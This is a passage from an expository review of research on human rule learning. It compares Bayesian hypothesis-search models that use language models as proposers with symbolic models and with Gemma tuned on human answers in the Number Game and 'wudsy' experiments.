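$$p(x \in C \mid X_{1:K}) \approx \sum_{C} w_C\,\mathbb{1}[x \in C], \qquad w_C = \frac{p(C)\prod_k p(X_k \mid C)}{\sum_{C'} p(C')\prod_k p(X_k \mid C')}$$

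This is a weighted vote, in which each proposed concept adds its weight to the numbers it contains. The table works through an invented case with four proposals after the example 16, ignoring $\epsilon$.

| Proposed concept | Invented prior | Members up to 100 | Prior divided by members | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 0.4 | 50 | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| Numbers from 10 to 20 | 0.3 | 11 | 0.027 | 0.35 |
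| Powers of two | 0.2 | 6 | 0.033 | 0.42 |
| Squares | 0.1 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.13 |

The number 64 is even, a power of two and a square, so its probability is 0.65. The number 17 gets 0.35, all of it from the interval, and 87 gets 0. If Codex had never proposed the interval, the probability of 64 would rise to 1, because the other three concepts all contain it, and the probability of 17 would fall to 0. No prior could fix this, because a prior can only weight the concepts on the list.

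The textbook version of this calculation, importance sampling, also divides each weight by the probability that the language model would propose the concept, so that concepts don't gain weight merely by being proposed often. These probabilities aren't available for GPT-4, which Ellis needed for a harder task, so Ellis's model counts each distinct concept once. On the Number Game, where Codex's probabilities are available, this shortcut fitted people's judgments slightly better than the textbook method. With the shortcut, the language model's probability of proposing a concept affects only whether the concept is considered. The prior and the likelihood determine its weight, so a concept Codex proposed 60 times in 100 has no advantage over one it proposed once.

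The prior comes in two versions. The pretrained prior is the probability that CodeGen, a small open model, assigns to the English phrase. The tuned prior first uses another small network to turn the phrase into a list of 384 numbers, $\phi(C)$, and then scores it with a list of 384 adjustable weights, $\theta$:

$$p_\theta(C) \propto \exp(\theta \cdot \phi(C))$$

To set the weights, the fitting procedure uses human judgments. Let $r$ be the share of people who said that a test item belonged to the concept after seeing some examples, or their average rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The procedure chooses the $\theta$ that makes this sum as large as possible:

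$$\sum_{(X_{1:K},\,x,\,r)} r \log p_\theta(x \in C \mid X_{1:K}) + (1-r)\log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(x \in C \mid X_{1:K})\bigr)$$

Each term is largest when the predicted probability equals $r$. The procedure uses only participants' judgments to infer the prior that would have produced them, so participants never have to describe what they were thinking.

Human bias can therefore enter the model through both Codex's proposals and the prior that ranks them. A good fit with the pretrained prior is some evidence that language models have acquired human preferences from training on text. The tuned prior is learned from people's answers in the task itself, so if the model fits well only with that prior, much of the fit is due to those answers.

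### English and Python in the Number Game

Ellis compared the model with the ratings that Tenenbaum's eight participants gave after each of eight sets of examples. With the pretrained prior, 50 to 100 proposals gave a decent fit to the average ratings, and with the tuned prior the fit was very close. When Codex proposed concepts without seeing the examples, the fit was poor because few of its guesses were relevant. Matching the average of eight people might take 50 to 100 proposals, but one person might need only a couple of dozen, which seems more believable than going through Tenenbaum's 5,000 or so hypotheses. DreamCoder searched about 10,000 programs for each set of examples and still fitted people less well.

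GPT-4's own judgments were very different from people's, but the comparison favored the model with the tuned prior. That model had about 400 adjustable parameters, while only two connected GPT-4's probabilities to the human ratings. GPT-4's probabilities also came in steps of 0.1, because it answered yes or no ten times for each number. The fitting left out each rating used for testing, but it could use ratings of other numbers given the same examples. Predicting people's ratings for a new set of examples would have been a harder test.

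Later work on a larger collection of Number Game responses suggests that adjusting a prior can help only a limited amount. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, started from Tenenbaum's model and fitted a separate prior probability to each of its 5,084 hypotheses. This barely raised the correlation with people's answers to new sets of examples, from 0.66 to 0.67. When they also let the likelihood of each hypothesis vary freely, the correlation rose to 0.78. One difficult case was the pair 66 and 78. Tenenbaum's model gives a probability of 0.53 to "multiples of 6" and only 0.05 to "even numbers", but people seem mostly to have missed the multiples of 6.

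A learner who works from a few guesses might also miss hypotheses that fit the examples. "Multiples of 6" comes to mind easily after 6, 12 and 18, but much less easily after 66 and 78. A prior can't capture this difference because, unlike a proposal distribution, it doesn't depend on the examples. This is only one possible interpretation, since Lake and colleagues also trained a network on the human answers, and it learned the same pattern without proposing hypotheses.

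Ellis also had Codex write its hypotheses directly in Python instead of English. The fit became significantly worse, even when the prior over Python programs was tuned to human judgments. The English hypotheses are also translated into Python, and only the set of numbers that a function accepts affects the prediction, so both versions can describe the same sets. The difference must therefore come from which sets Codex proposed and how highly the prior ranked them. Short English phrases may match the concepts that people find natural better than short pieces of code do. Another possible explanation is that the network behind the tuned prior, which was built to represent sentences, may not represent code well.

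Either way, it is hard to treat the programs that a language model writes as a direct record of its inductive bias, because the same model had a different bias depending on whether the prompt asked for a phrase or a function.

### Learning what "wudsy" means

The harder test used data that psychologists had collected to find out which logical building blocks people think with. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, told participants that "wudsy" was a word in an alien language. Participants saw 25 sets of one to five objects, one set at a time, with objects varying in shape, colour and size. For each set, they judged which objects were wudsy and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen. After a mistake, they had to wait five seconds. There were 108 rules for what counted as wudsy (Ellis counts 112), ranging from "blue" to "the same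 shape as one of the largest but not one of the largest". The experiment ran online with 1,596 people. Each rule had two sequences of objects, and about 20 people saw each sequence. People got 78% of the answers right, while chance was 56%.

To model these data, Ellis had GPT-4 propose about 100 rules after each set, in ten lists of ten, and kept all earlier proposals as candidates. Codex again translated them into Python. The likelihood now weights recent sets more heavily than older ones, multiplying the log-likelihood of the set $j$ steps back by $(1+j)^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, for example, a set three steps back counts half as much as the latest one. Ellis fitted the model on one sequence for each rule and tested it on the other, using the first 15 sets.

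This model accounted for 81% of the variation in people's answers, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. It also reproduced some of their mistakes. When the rule was that an object had to be the largest in the set and also blue, both people and the model seem to have learned "the largest blue object". Tuning the prior probably mattered so much here because the pretrained prior was very sensitive to how a rule was worded, and a logical rule can be worded in many ways. When Ellis tuned the prior for correct answers instead of human ones, the model became slightly more accurate than people but fitted their answers less well.

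Some of the remaining 19% is probably noise, because when 20 people answer a question, the share who say yes has a standard error of up to 0.11.

The test favours the model because the same rules appeared in the fitting data and the test data, with different objects. As Lake and colleagues point out, the original researchers did not design this split for models that learn a great deal from data. A prior with 384 weights could have learned which of these rules people tend to find. Ellis's two new rules, "the majority colour" and "the least common colour", partly address this problem, because the prior was fitted before anyone collected data on them. The model learned the first rule after two sets of objects and the second after four, while people needed three for the second. But only about eight people saw each rule, and most came from an academic department's message channel.

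The main competing model was the symbolic program learner that could not express these two rules. Its 28 primitives came from the designers of the original experiment. It fitted people somewhat less well than Ellis's model and needed far more search. It looks for rules by making small random changes to a logical expression and tending to keep the changes that help. It took about a million of these steps for each set in each sequence of objects, compared with 100 proposals from GPT-4. Ellis puts the total at about a billion steps, but the count in the appendix is nearer five billion.

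The symbolic search also had an unfair advantage, because it pooled candidate rules from every sequence, including sets of objects that the participants hadn't yet seen. But a single GPT-4 proposal takes far more computation than one small change to an expression, and GPT-4 had already undergone an enormous amount of training. The number of proposals therefore measures how many ideas a learner has to consider, but it is a poor measure of the total computation behind them.

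Adding a way of counting colours to the symbolic model's language would let it express the two new rules, but somebody would have to think of this beforehand, and then do the same for the next unexpected concept.

### Is English the language people think in?

The "wudsy" data contain some evidence against the idea that people think in something like English, which Ellis's results could be taken to support. Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants at three points to write down what "wudsy" meant. Some participants were learning a rule that picked out the single tallest object and excluded ties, and others a rule that allowed ties, but both groups wrote "tallest". Piantadosi and colleagues took this as some evidence that participants did not represent the rules in natural language, since the English descriptions were often ambiguous between rules.

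This is suggestive but not conclusive, because people may type a short version of a longer thought. Ellis's model doesn't require people to think in English. It uses English as a convenient approximation of whatever they do think in, and gets its precision from the Python translation. Whether "tallest" allows ties therefore depends on Codex's translation rather than on the participants.

There is a similar gap between the Bayesian calculation and what any one person does. Piantadosi and colleagues found that individual participants often got the rule suddenly and then answered almost perfectly. The learning curves look gradual only because people get the rule at different times. In the invented example above, the model gave 64 a probability of 0.65. This could describe a group in which everyone weighs four concepts, or one in which each person has settled on a single concept and for 65% of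 them that concept contains 64. Ellis modelled group averages, which can't be used to tell these cases apart.

Piantadosi and colleagues found that, at any point in learning, nearly all the posterior probability falls on ten or fewer rules. A learner who considers only a few rules could therefore come close to the full Bayesian calculation.

### Newer language models and list functions

Codex, CodeGen and GPT-4 date from 2021 to 2023 and are several generations old. Ellis reran the Number Game with one other model from that period, Meta's Llama 2. It could replace Codex as the translator with no loss. When Llama 2 generated the proposals, the fit was worse with few samples but nearly as good with many.

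Work with newer models has mostly changed the task or dropped part of the algorithm. Bazigaran and Sohn found that o1-mini's unaided answers in the Number Game were best described by a version of Tenenbaum's model with no prior, which picks the hypothesis that makes the examples most probable. That version was the worst at describing people's answers. So o1-mini lacked the weighting and averaging that Ellis's approach adds. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), however, reported that language models by themselves fitted people's learning of logical rules better than symbolic models did.

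Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, tested a closely related method with GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) on the 100 list functions of Rule and colleagues. In that experiment, a participant had eleven turns at each function. On each turn they saw a new list of numbers and predicted what the hidden rule would turn it into, having seen the correct results of all the earlier turns, so the first prediction was a blind guess and the last drew on ten examples. The average accuracy was 0.521.

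In Parab and colleagues' version, GPT-4o reads the examples and writes 64 hypotheses in English, then condenses them to eight in response to another prompt. For each of the eight, it writes eight Python programs. If none of those programs reproduces all the examples, GPT-4o receives the error messages and has up to three rounds to correct them. The program that reproduces the most examples makes the prediction. Parab and colleagues compared this method with prompting a model for a program directly.

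| Learner | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.521 | 0.202 |
| GPT-4o, with English hypotheses first | 0.487 | 0.326 |
| GPT-4o, writing a program directly | 0.359 | 0.309 |
| Codex, writing a program directly | 0.322 | 0.467 |

The hypothesis search comes close to people's average score, but its only Bayesian step is discarding programs that don't fit. It has no prior and no weighted vote among programs that fit equally well, so it is unclear what Bayesian inference adds to the average score on list functions. The comparison with the direct method doesn't show that English helps either, because the search used up to 257 calls to GPT-4o on each problem and the direct method used one. Some of the gain may come from having more tries.

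To find where the search failed, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each hypothesis matched the true rule. A correct hypothesis appeared among the 64 on only 46.4% of turns, though 100% was impossible because the first turn has no examples. Condensing the list removed the correct hypothesis in about a quarter of these cases, leaving one on 34.5% of turns. When a correct hypothesis survived both stages, the final program got the test item right 95.9% of the time. Better hypotheses would therefore help much more than better reasoning about them.

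The scores may also overstate how often the search found the rule. According to the same judge, 45.4% of the programs that got the test item right did not implement the true rule, since a wrong program can easily get a single item right. People can also answer correctly without having found the rule. In *Use of symbolic inductive biases for few-shot learning in humans and machines*, a symbolic model searched for a program that agreed with each participant's predictions on turns without feedback, then predicted the same person's other answers better than chance. This worked even for people who never learned the function, so they were probably following a wrong rule rather than guessing. Language models showed similar patterns.

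### Language models that write the whole model

In both Ellis's method and hypothesis search, a researcher decides beforehand what a hypothesis looks like and how to test it. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) wants the language model to build the situation as well. He argues that thinking must come first and language must extend it, because infants and animals make sensible guesses about the world without language. Even a small language model such as GPT-2 predicts the brain's responses to sentences and how long people take to read them. It therefore makes sense to use these models for what language does in the mind and something else for the reasoning.

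Tenenbaum favours doing the reasoning with probabilistic programs, which include random choices. Such a program can describe how a situation might have come about. Running it many times and keeping only the runs that agree with the known facts gives a posterior. Suppose Sam and Kay are each equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong player always beats a weak one, and a coin decides when they are equal. If Sam beats Kay, Sam is strong in three quarters of the runs with that result. Somebody then mentions that Kay had a stomach bug and played like a weak player. The program needs a new line for this, and the probability that Sam is strong drops to two thirds, because beating a sick opponent is weaker evidence of strength.

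Tenenbaum and colleagues tested a system on similar stories, in which people judged players' strength and effort from the results of matches. A language model recalls relevant background in plain English, for example that strong athletes probably try harder, then writes a small probabilistic program for that story, which the system runs to answer the question. The essay calls this a model synthesis architecture, and describes its judgments as quantitatively similar to people's and better than those of the language model alone. Its advantage was especially clear when the stories included new details that other participants had invented, such as an energy drink or a bad night's sleep. An earlier system translated verbal descriptions of stacked blocks into simulations and predicted which colour of block people expected to fall off the table, almost as accurately as a hand-written model that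 worked from pictures.

Part of the essay's case against using language models alone rests on specific failures of models from 2024 and 2025, and will soon be out of date. The argument for combining them with Bayesian inference could still hold as models improve. If a future language model matched people's judgments unaided, psychologists would still want to know how people reach those judgments, and a short program that anyone can read and change is one possible explanation.

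But this divides the labour differently from Ellis's model, in which the language model proposes a list of hypotheses and a separate prior ranks them. In the sports stories, the language model also supplies the prior, because it determines which factors matter, how they depend on each other and how likely each value is. Bayesian inference only works out the consequences consistently. If the system, like people, assumes that strong athletes try harder, that assumption came from the language model. Tenenbaum concedes that human scientists wrote at least part of the code in the most successful earlier models, and that it is an open question whether the mind works this way at all.

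Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, show that a language model can be trained to approximate the results of Bayesian inference without running a program when it answers. They had a language model write more than 10,000 scenarios, mostly about sports, health and everyday situations, along with probabilistic programs for them. They then trained two small open models to give the programs' answers directly. Before training, Llama 3 8B spread its probability erratically and favored multiples of ten. Afterwards, its answers were closer to the programs' and agreed better with people's judgments about sports stories. If the trained model resembles people, then a person's Bayesian-looking answers don't tell us whether a separate process of Bayesian inference produced them.

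### Where the proposals come from

The obvious objection to all these models is that they explain how people judge ideas but not how people come up with them. Ellis acknowledges this inadequacy. The account doesn't explain how the process that suggests hypotheses works or how people come to have it. It only requires a process that is unreliable but right often enough to avoid millions of attempts, and a language model meets that requirement.

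One could defend this view by arguing that it doesn't matter exactly where the hypotheses come from, because weighing them corrects for a poor source. The Llama 2 result supports this up to a point, since a weaker model nearly caught up when it could make enough proposals. The choice of language model hardly matters with hundreds of proposals, but the account is psychologically plausible only if people need few, and with a couple of dozen the choice determines much of the answer.

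Piriyakulkij and colleagues outline an explanation. They regard a language model as a fast associative process, like the one that brings ideas to mind in people, and think it has picked up human priors from text. They avoid models trained to reason at length before answering, because they think human associative learning is closer to plain pretraining than to the heavily supervised training that follows it. If they are right, a model's proposals should become less like people's as developers train it further after pretraining. Their account doesn't explain why a particular idea occurs to someone after a particular example.

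There is also some direct evidence that language models and children propose different hypotheses. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) compared children with models that used GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 to suggest rules as the evidence came in. As the evidence became less certain, both children and models could complete the task without having found a rule that generalised. The simplest model kept one hypothesis until the evidence went against it and then drew another, as a long-standing theory says people do. But its hypotheses, like those of the other models, differed from the children's. These differences came from the language model and its prompt, and to describe them the researchers had to fit a second, more interpretable model to the language model's choices. Because the language model needed its own cognitive model, using it as a stand-in for how children generate hypotheses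 hasn't explained much.

Prompts can also build in human biases by hand. For the logical rules, Ellis prompted GPT-4 to make its rules as simple and general as possible, and gave examples such as "the biggest yellow object". A preference for simple rules is one of the best-established human biases, and this prompt supplied some of it. Ellis found that using a single prompt for all the rules, instead of separate prompts for simple and complex ones, lowered the R² only from 0.81 to 0.80, but both prompts included the instruction to keep rules simple.

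The objection also applies to the competing symbolic model, which began with 28 primitives that researchers had picked and does not explain how people came to have them. The symbolic model is easier to test, though, because researchers can remove a primitive and see which predictions change, whereas with GPT-4 they can only swap the model or reword the prompt.

A direct test is possible, though, because participants in the "wudsy" experiment wrote down their current idea after 5, 10 and 25 sets of objects. The original researchers left these descriptions unanalysed because many were ambiguous. One could give a language model the same objects and compare its first few proposals with what people wrote at the same point. Researchers would still have to decide what each person meant by words like "tallest", perhaps by checking which objects that person later chose.

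## The view that a language model tuned on human answers is a theory of rule learning

In Ellis's account of the "wudsy" experiment, GPT-4 generates candidate rules and a Bayesian calculation chooses among them. Alyssa Loo, Ellie Pavlick and Roman Feiman used language models without this calculation in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025). They described the objects in words, such as "small blue rectangle", and the models labelled each object "True" or "False", with the correct labels of earlier objects in the prompt. The researchers then trained one model further on the labels that people had given. They think that such a model may be a new theory of how people learn logical rules.

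### Two conditions for a rival theory

Their argument responds to one that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, prominent defenders of symbolic theories of mind, made in the 1980s. Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a neural network could carry out logical operations, as Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943, but held that such a network would be a "mere implementation" of the symbolic theory, roughly as a chip implements a program. Networks without built-in logic learned slowly and generalised badly at the time, so psychologists had little reason to treat them as models of reasoning.

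According to Loo and colleagues, a language model counts as a competing theory only if it fits people's behaviour at least as well as the best symbolic model and works differently. Language models are good candidates because they learn whatever they use in place of "and", "or" and "not", whereas researchers choose a symbolic model's operators. They have a general-purpose architecture and are trained to predict the next word. The operators they learn might differ from the ones in logic textbooks. For example, a model might have something close to "or" that works for colours and shapes but not for every subject, and people's "or" might be like that too.

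### Labelling objects and stating rules

The first experiment tested whether any model could learn the rules without extra training. Loo and colleagues gave ten models one sequence of about 75 objects for each of the 112 rules. They compared each model's accuracy on the last quarter of each sequence with that of the roughly 22 people who saw the same sequence. Thirty-four of the rules need only "and", "or" and "not", like "blue or small". The other 78 are quantified rules, which also need ideas like "all", "some" or "the only", as in "the only blue object in the set".

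| Learner | All rules | Rules with only "and", "or", "not" | Quantified rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.835 | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.840 | 0.969 | 0.784 |
| GPT-4 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.737 |

Gemma-7B, a small open model that Google released in 2024, scored in the bottom quarter of the human range on 12.5% of the rules, compared with 17.0% for GPT-4 and about 18% for a randomly chosen participant. By this measure, both models performed like ordinary participants, though the test slightly favoured Gemma because it received the correct label after every object, whereas people had to label a whole set before they saw the answers.

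A model could label the sets correctly by a method no person would use, so in the second experiment GPT-4 had to state its current rule before labelling each new set. The researchers translated these rules into Python, using GPT-3.5 for a first draft, and checked by hand all the translations for the 34 simpler rules and for a sample of 16 quantified ones. They compared GPT-4's rules with the single most probable rule in the symbolic Bayesian model that Piantadosi and colleagues built for this task.

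On the simpler rules, GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, but its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 15 of the 34 rules (44.1%), compared with 28 (82.4%) for the Bayesian model. On the quantified rules, GPT-4 never ended with an equivalent rule, while the Bayesian model did for 22.7%. None of GPT-4's final rules contained a quantifier. The examples below show what share of the labels seen so far each rule accounts for.

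| True rule | GPT-4's final rule | Bayesian model's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not a circle | Triangle or rectangle (1.00) | Not a circle (1.00) |
| Blue or small | Small triangle or small rectangle (0.70) | Blue or small (1.00) |
| A circle or blue, but not both | Large green circle or medium yellow circle (0.71) | A circle exactly when it is yellow or green (1.00) |
| The only blue object | Small blue rectangle or triangle (0.82) | Larger than itself (0.86) |
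| Same colour as another object | Large circle, medium triangle, or small circle that isn't green (0.39) | Same colour as an object of another size or shape (1.00) |

The Bayesian model's fourth rule gives "no" for every object, because no object is larger than itself. It still matches 86% of the labels because few objects are labeled "yes", so these scores are easy to overrate.

GPT-4 seems to form its rules by joining descriptions of objects that were correct in earlier examples. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may do the same, and so lack the strong preference for short rules that the Bayesian model assumes. The experiment gives this conjecture little support. GPT-4 was prompted to make its rule consistent with every label so far, and the easiest way to do that after an example that doesn't fit the rule is to add another clause. There were also no human rules to compare with GPT-4's,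 because the original researchers had not analysed their participants' descriptions.

Loo and colleagues take the 96.3% agreement between GPT-4's stated rules and its labels as a sign that both come from a common representation of the rule. But GPT-4 may simply have followed the rule it had just written down. Its accuracy also fell when it had to state a rule, from 0.987 to 0.934 on the simpler rules and from 0.737 to 0.687 on the quantified ones, so it may well have used a different method in the first experiment.

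*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), an unfinished follow-up at Brown, contains some evidence against a shared representation behind labels and stated rules. In its experiments, a small Llama 3.1 model labeled an object and then stated its rule. Copying internal activity between a normal run and one with a reversed label could flip the label for the two rules tested, but it never changed the stated rule along with it. Replacing the label the model had written with the opposite one changed the stated rule about 90% of the time, which looks like the model justifying its label after the fact. However, the model was probably too small to do both tasks well, and GPT-4 may be different.

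### Training on people's mistakes

The argument depends mostly on the third experiment. Loo and colleagues tuned a language model on human answers, because the Bayesian models also had parameters fitted to such answers. They used Gemma because its weights are public. For each object in the training sequences, tuning moved Gemma's probability of "True" towards the share of people who had given that label. Ellis had fitted his prior with the same formula, but he adjusted only 384 weights. Loo and colleagues adjusted more than 100 million parameters, about 2% of Gemma, using roughly 8,400 of these human shares (112 rules with about 75 objects each).

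They then tested Gemma on the other sequence for each rule, which it had not seen. Its R² with people's answers was 0.848, up from about 0.48 before tuning. Ellis's hybrid reached 0.81, but on only the first 15 sets of objects, so the difference means little. The tuned model fit people's answers significantly better than the symbolic Bayesian model did.

People's accuracy dropped sharply at certain objects, probably because these contradicted the rule most people had in mind, and the tuned model's accuracy often dropped at the same objects. When the tuned model learned a rule, its answers along the way usually resembled people's. The Bayesian model learned more rules, including some that most people failed to learn, but its answers along the way often differed from people's.

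People's answers become more correct as they learn, so any learner that gets the rules right will agree with many of those answers. To find out how much of the R² of 0.848 came from this agreement, the researchers tuned a second copy of Gemma on the correct labels of the same training sequences. Its accuracy late in learning was 0.927, well above people's, but its R² was only 0.576.

A better learner can be a worse model of people. Suppose, for example, that most participants settle on a rule that wrongly excludes object B and wrongly includes object C.

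| Object | Correct label | Share of people saying yes | Perfect learner | Learner with people's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | Yes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | No | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | No | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The perfect learner has an R² of 0.17 with human answers, while the other learner, which favors the wrong answer on half the objects, has an R² of 0.99.

The two copies of Gemma were tuned on the same objects and differed only in their labels, so the gap between 0.576 and 0.848 can't be due to success at the task. Most of it presumably comes from people's mistakes and hesitations, but some may come from the form of the labels. Correct labels are either true or false, so tuning on them pushes Gemma's probabilities towards 0 and 1, whereas the human shares are often in between. A model could therefore favour the same wrong answers as people and still fit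 their responses less well because its probabilities are too extreme.

If anything, the comparison makes it more likely that Gemma fits people because it was trained on their answers. Practice at the task raised R² from about 0.48 to 0.576, and the rest of the gain came only when the training data included people's errors.

### New rules, familiar parts

As in Ellis's test of the hybrid model, Gemma was tuned and tested on the same rules, so it could have learned something specific to each rule, for instance that people rarely work out "the same shape as one of the largest but not one of the largest". In the fourth experiment, Loo and colleagues tuned another copy on 92 rules and tested it on the remaining 20, chosen at random. It fitted people's answers to those 20 about as well as the copy tuned on all 112, and much better than the untuned model (p < 0.0001), so memorised facts about particular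 rules can't explain the improvement.

The 20 test rules share their parts with the 92 training rules. For example, Gemma had trained on "a circle or blue, but not both" and on its opposite, and the test included "a circle or not blue, but not both". The original researchers built up their set of rules systematically, so a random selection from it will usually leave close relatives in the training data. Training on no rules with a certain component, such as "but not both", and then testing on those rules would have been stricter.

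The researchers came close to this with Ellis's two extra rules, "the majority colour" and "the least common colour", which are unlike any of the 112. On these, the tuned Gemma behaved almost exactly like the untuned one. Adding "the least common colour" to the training data raised R² on "the majority colour" only from 0 to 0.22. So tuning had given Gemma, or brought out in it, a human-like way of learning combinations of familiar parts, but this didn't extend to a new kind of part. That is a serious limit for a psychologist who wants to know what people prefer in general.

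The hybrid model, by contrast, learned both colour rules, probably because GPT-4 suggests rules, Python checks them and the prior weighs them, whereas Gemma has to do all three at once when it chooses between "True" and "False". Gemma can surely interpret the word "majority" in a sentence, but that ability didn't affect its labels. GPT-4 is also much larger than Gemma, so the difference in results may not be due to the approach alone.

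Loo and colleagues consider whether tuning taught Gemma new concepts or changed the weight it gave to concepts it already had from pretraining, making its prior more human. They lean towards the second explanation because the untuned model was already accurate and the tuned one stayed near chance on some rules that people do learn, such as "same colour as another object". If tuning could easily add concepts, it should have added the ones needed for those rules.

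### Did tuning put the human bias in?

On the reweighting account, a language model learns concepts in pretraining and learns which of them to prefer from human answers. But those preferences are the inductive bias that the model is supposed to explain. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* raises the objection that the tuned model and the Bayesian model may fit people's answers better only because both had access to human data. In the same project, newer Llama and Gemma 2 models without this tuning all correlated poorly with people's answers, although the larger ones did the task well.

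Tuning on human answers isn't enough by itself, though. The project also compared how well models predicted people's next answer after agreeing with them five times in a row, which reduces the advantage of being accurate. The tuned Gemma beat the Bayesian model, but GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, did worse than the Bayesian model even after similar tuning. What Gemma gained from its larger size and pretraining therefore also matters.

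Researchers who study other human-like biases in language models also have to work out whether tuning created a bias or revealed one from pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) proposes separating the two by tuning models on each other's data. A bias created by tuning should appear in whichever model is tuned on that data, while a bias from pretraining should stay with the original model. A similar test for rule learning would tune several pretrained models on the same human answers and check whether they still differ on new kinds of rule.

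Loo and colleagues can fairly reply that the Bayesian models also learned from human answers, and nobody says that this disqualifies those models. But a psychologist can read the fitted probability of each operator in the symbolic model and say what people seem to prefer. Nobody can yet do this with the changes that tuning makes to Gemma, and Loo and colleagues grant that it is hard to know what the model learns in tuning.

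Researchers have differed on how much a match in behaviour between models and people shows. Feiman told The Brown Daily Herald (*LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, 2026) that the study had changed his mind about whether neural networks could reason logically. David Badre, a psychologist at Brown who had no part in the study, thought it suggested that the networks were "relying on similar underlying computations" to people's. Jake Russin, a postdoctoral researcher, was more cautious. Language models train on human language, which rewards them for mimicking human thinking, so it is hard to tell shared principles from imitation. This concern is stronger for a model that has also trained on human answers from the same experiment.

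Researchers who favour hybrid models have also kept developing them without tuning a language model. In the latest experiments by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, GPT-4 proposes rules, and a Bayesian procedure keeps a small pool of them and revises it as each example arrives. On 250 list functions, a model with five proposals matched people's accuracy far better than a symbolic search through up to 500,000 programs. They report that language models on their own did not reproduce human behaviour in their tasks. They didn't test a model tuned on people's answers, so this finding is not evidence against Loo and colleagues' result.

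Their approach does have parts that a researcher can change. In one version of the Number Game, people who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on numbers around 30, and stick with that idea even after 24, 21, 36 and 39 suggest multiples of three. People who also have to memorise distracting numbers can be even more attached to their first idea. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced the effect of distraction by cutting the pool of rules from 70 to 20. It isn't clear which of Gemma's hundred million tuned parameters one would change to model a distracted person.

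### Rival to symbols, or a way of having them?

The second condition, that the language model must work differently from the symbolic one, has weaker support than the first. The evidence for it comes mostly from GPT-4's long-winded rules, while the evidence that a model fits people comes from the tuned Gemma, whose rules nobody has examined. Loo and colleagues reason that a mere implementation of the Bayesian model would not have fitted people better than the Bayesian model itself. That rules out an exact copy, but the network could still approximate Bayesian inference with a different set of operators. They list this possibility, and many psychologists would call such a network another symbolic theory.

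Pavlick had made a broader case with four colleagues in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025). They review three abilities that psychologists have long taken as signs of symbols in the mind, and find all of them to some degree in modern networks. The first is combining familiar ideas in new ways. The second is producing things never seen before. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generates have a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data has. The third is having inductive biases strong enough to learn from a few examples. Networks trained from scratch are poor at this, but pretraining can give a network quite different biases. Neither networks nor people are perfectly systematic, and networks trained by meta-learning capture the variety in people's answers better than purely symbolic models do.

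Their conclusion depends on a distinction by the vision scientist David Marr. A computational-level explanation states what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution looks like, and an algorithmic-level one states the steps and representations the system uses. Griffiths and colleagues keep symbols in computational-level explanations. At the algorithmic level, they think the old evidence for symbols no longer counts, because networks without explicit symbols now show the same behavior. Anyone who believes that people think in symbols step by step needs new evidence, or a demonstration that the networks implement symbols.

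This position is more careful and easier to defend than the claim that language models are a rival theory. It includes a version of the objection to tuning, which is that the networks show these abilities only after training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, code and mathematics. They also need trillions of words, while a child needs perhaps 10 to 100 million. Griffiths and colleagues regard this difference as a sign that the networks lack human-like inductive biases before training. After pretraining, a network's bias may resemble an adult's without having developed in a similar way.

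Tom McCoy, another of the five, has since found signs that networks do implement symbols. A symbolic structure is more than a bag of parts, since "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same words. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one list of numbers (a vector) per word, it couldn't tell them apart. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, instead pair each word's vector $f_i$ with a vector $r_i$ for its role, such as subject or object. They multiply every number in one by every number in the other, and add up the results:

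$$E = W\Bigl(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Bigr) + b$$

Here $\otimes$ stands for that multiplication, and $W$ and $b$ only stretch and shift the result to suit a particular network. The researchers fitted this formula to the internal representations of seven language models, then replaced those representations with the formula's output. The models' behaviour hardly changed. Editing the formula also had predictable effects. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were clever.

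The tests covered logic and computer code as well as language, so they are relevant to the kind of material in the "wudsy" task. But they concern how a network represents its input, and rule learning also requires inventing and revising a rule. A model could represent "small blue rectangle" as a symbolic structure and still choose its labels by something more like resemblance to earlier examples.

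The symbolic approach has an unsolved problem too, because researchers can seldom tell from learning data which operators people have. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, illustrate this with the 65,536 possible categories of objects that differ in four yes-or-no features. With nine logical operators, every category has a formula of at most eight symbols, but some need 35 if the only operators are "or" and "not". They also report simulations in which Fausto Carcassi and Szymanik gave artificial learners a known set of operators, tried to recover it from the learning data, and succeeded in well under 1% of the simulated experiments.

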